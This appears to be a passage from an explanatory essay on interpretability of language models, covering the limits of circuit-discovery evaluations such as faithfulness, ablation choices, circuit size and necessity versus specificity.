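A graph explanation usually concerns one prediction, but a circuit is meant to cover a whole task, so the result depends on which examples represent the task. In one set of results in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a GPT-2 circuit found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. A negative score means that the circuit did worse than replacing every component.

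Evaluators who remove a component must also replace it with something, such as zero, an average value or a value from another sentence. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, reasonable changes to such choices often alter the score significantly. Evaluators must decide which connections to keep, too. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), most studies keep all of a selected component's outgoing connections, which can inflate the score because the circuit may use connections that the method never identified.

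Circuit sizes have no common unit. An edge in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark can join two whole attention heads, while an edge in the sparse models is a single weight. The size of a circuit with 9 weights therefore can't be compared directly with that of a circuit with 1,000 edges between larger components.

Necessity is the weakest part of the analogy. Removing a few edges can greatly reduce faithfulness even when a sufficient circuit is large. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of how models represent living things, found that replacing the 20 highest-ranked edges cut faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models tested. This resembles an AND rule, where the smallest flipping set is much smaller than the smallest sufficient set. But those edges may also be essential for much else the model does.

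*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured a specificity gap, the difference between the damage to a circuit's own task and the damage to other tasks. Circuits found by EAP-IG had an average necessity of 0.56 to 0.59, depending on the replacement value, but a specificity gap of only about one percentage point. Circuits found by RelP, another method, had a necessity of 0.11 to 0.14 but a gap of 5 to 7 points. A high necessity score can therefore come from general damage to the model.

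Even a specific circuit whose removal changes the answer is not a counterfactual explanation, because a loan applicant can change an input but can't switch off an attention head. Getting a counterfactual from a circuit requires working out which input change would make the circuit give a different answer, as Gao and colleagues did with the long lists.
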